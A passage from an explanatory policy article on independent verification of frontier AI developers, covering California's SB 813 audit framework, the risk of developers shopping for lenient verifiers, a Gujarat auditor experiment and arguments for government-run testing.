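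In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht fears that governments would also lose the expertise they have, because officials who hand over the work will have less reason to follow the technology closely. He compares private verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the sellers of the securities they rated. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011).

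### California's SB 813

California enacted a limited version of the idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Fathom, the policy organisation that Freedman runs, was the bill's official source, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill too. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up the following process:

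1. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for choosing independent verification organisations and procedures for removing them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An auditor applies to the agency, describing its qualifications and the tests it plans to use. The agency considers its expertise and its independence from the companies it would assess.
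3. A developer may hire one of the approved organisations, but does not have to. It can pay the organisation market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
4. Each organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance. It can redact sensitive details but must keep them for five years.
5. If someone sues a developer for harm, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

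The bill lacks two central parts of a regulatory market, since the state sets no safety outcome and developers don't have to hire anyone. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Demand for audits would have to come from customers, insurers and developers worried about lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would add a mandate for the largest developers.

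Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The 2025 version that Leicht criticised would have protected verified developers from liability, and a version from January 2026 would have created a state AI safety commission. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", whereas the final law defines audits by what developers need to comply with state law. Without the liability shield, a careless developer cannot use a lax audit to escape liability, but developers also have less reason to pay for an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

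Private verification has also been slow to arrive. A California Senate committee first approved SB 813 in April 2025, 32 months before the agency's deadline. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it would double eight times in that period.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer that can choose its verifier has an obvious reason to choose an easy one. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of failing a dangerous model. A developer that uses one verifier has a 30 per cent chance of passing. If it can try all five and publish only a favourable report, its chance of passing at least once is:

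1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

SB 813 lets the agency remove verifiers that ignore standards or have conflicts of interest, but it does not require anyone to disclose a failed assessment.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of factories and assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone.

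California could assign AI verifiers in the same way, but the verifiers would then no longer compete for customers, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that competition to improve verification methods. Officials could instead make verifiers compete on accuracy by planting known flaws in test models and giving more work to those that find them. The state would need its own skilled testers to do that.

Khan questions whether the private system is worth building yet. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but she counts only about five frontier developers. A government team might start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies it tests. She accepts that a mix of government and private testing could make sense later, as developers release more models and use more of them internally.
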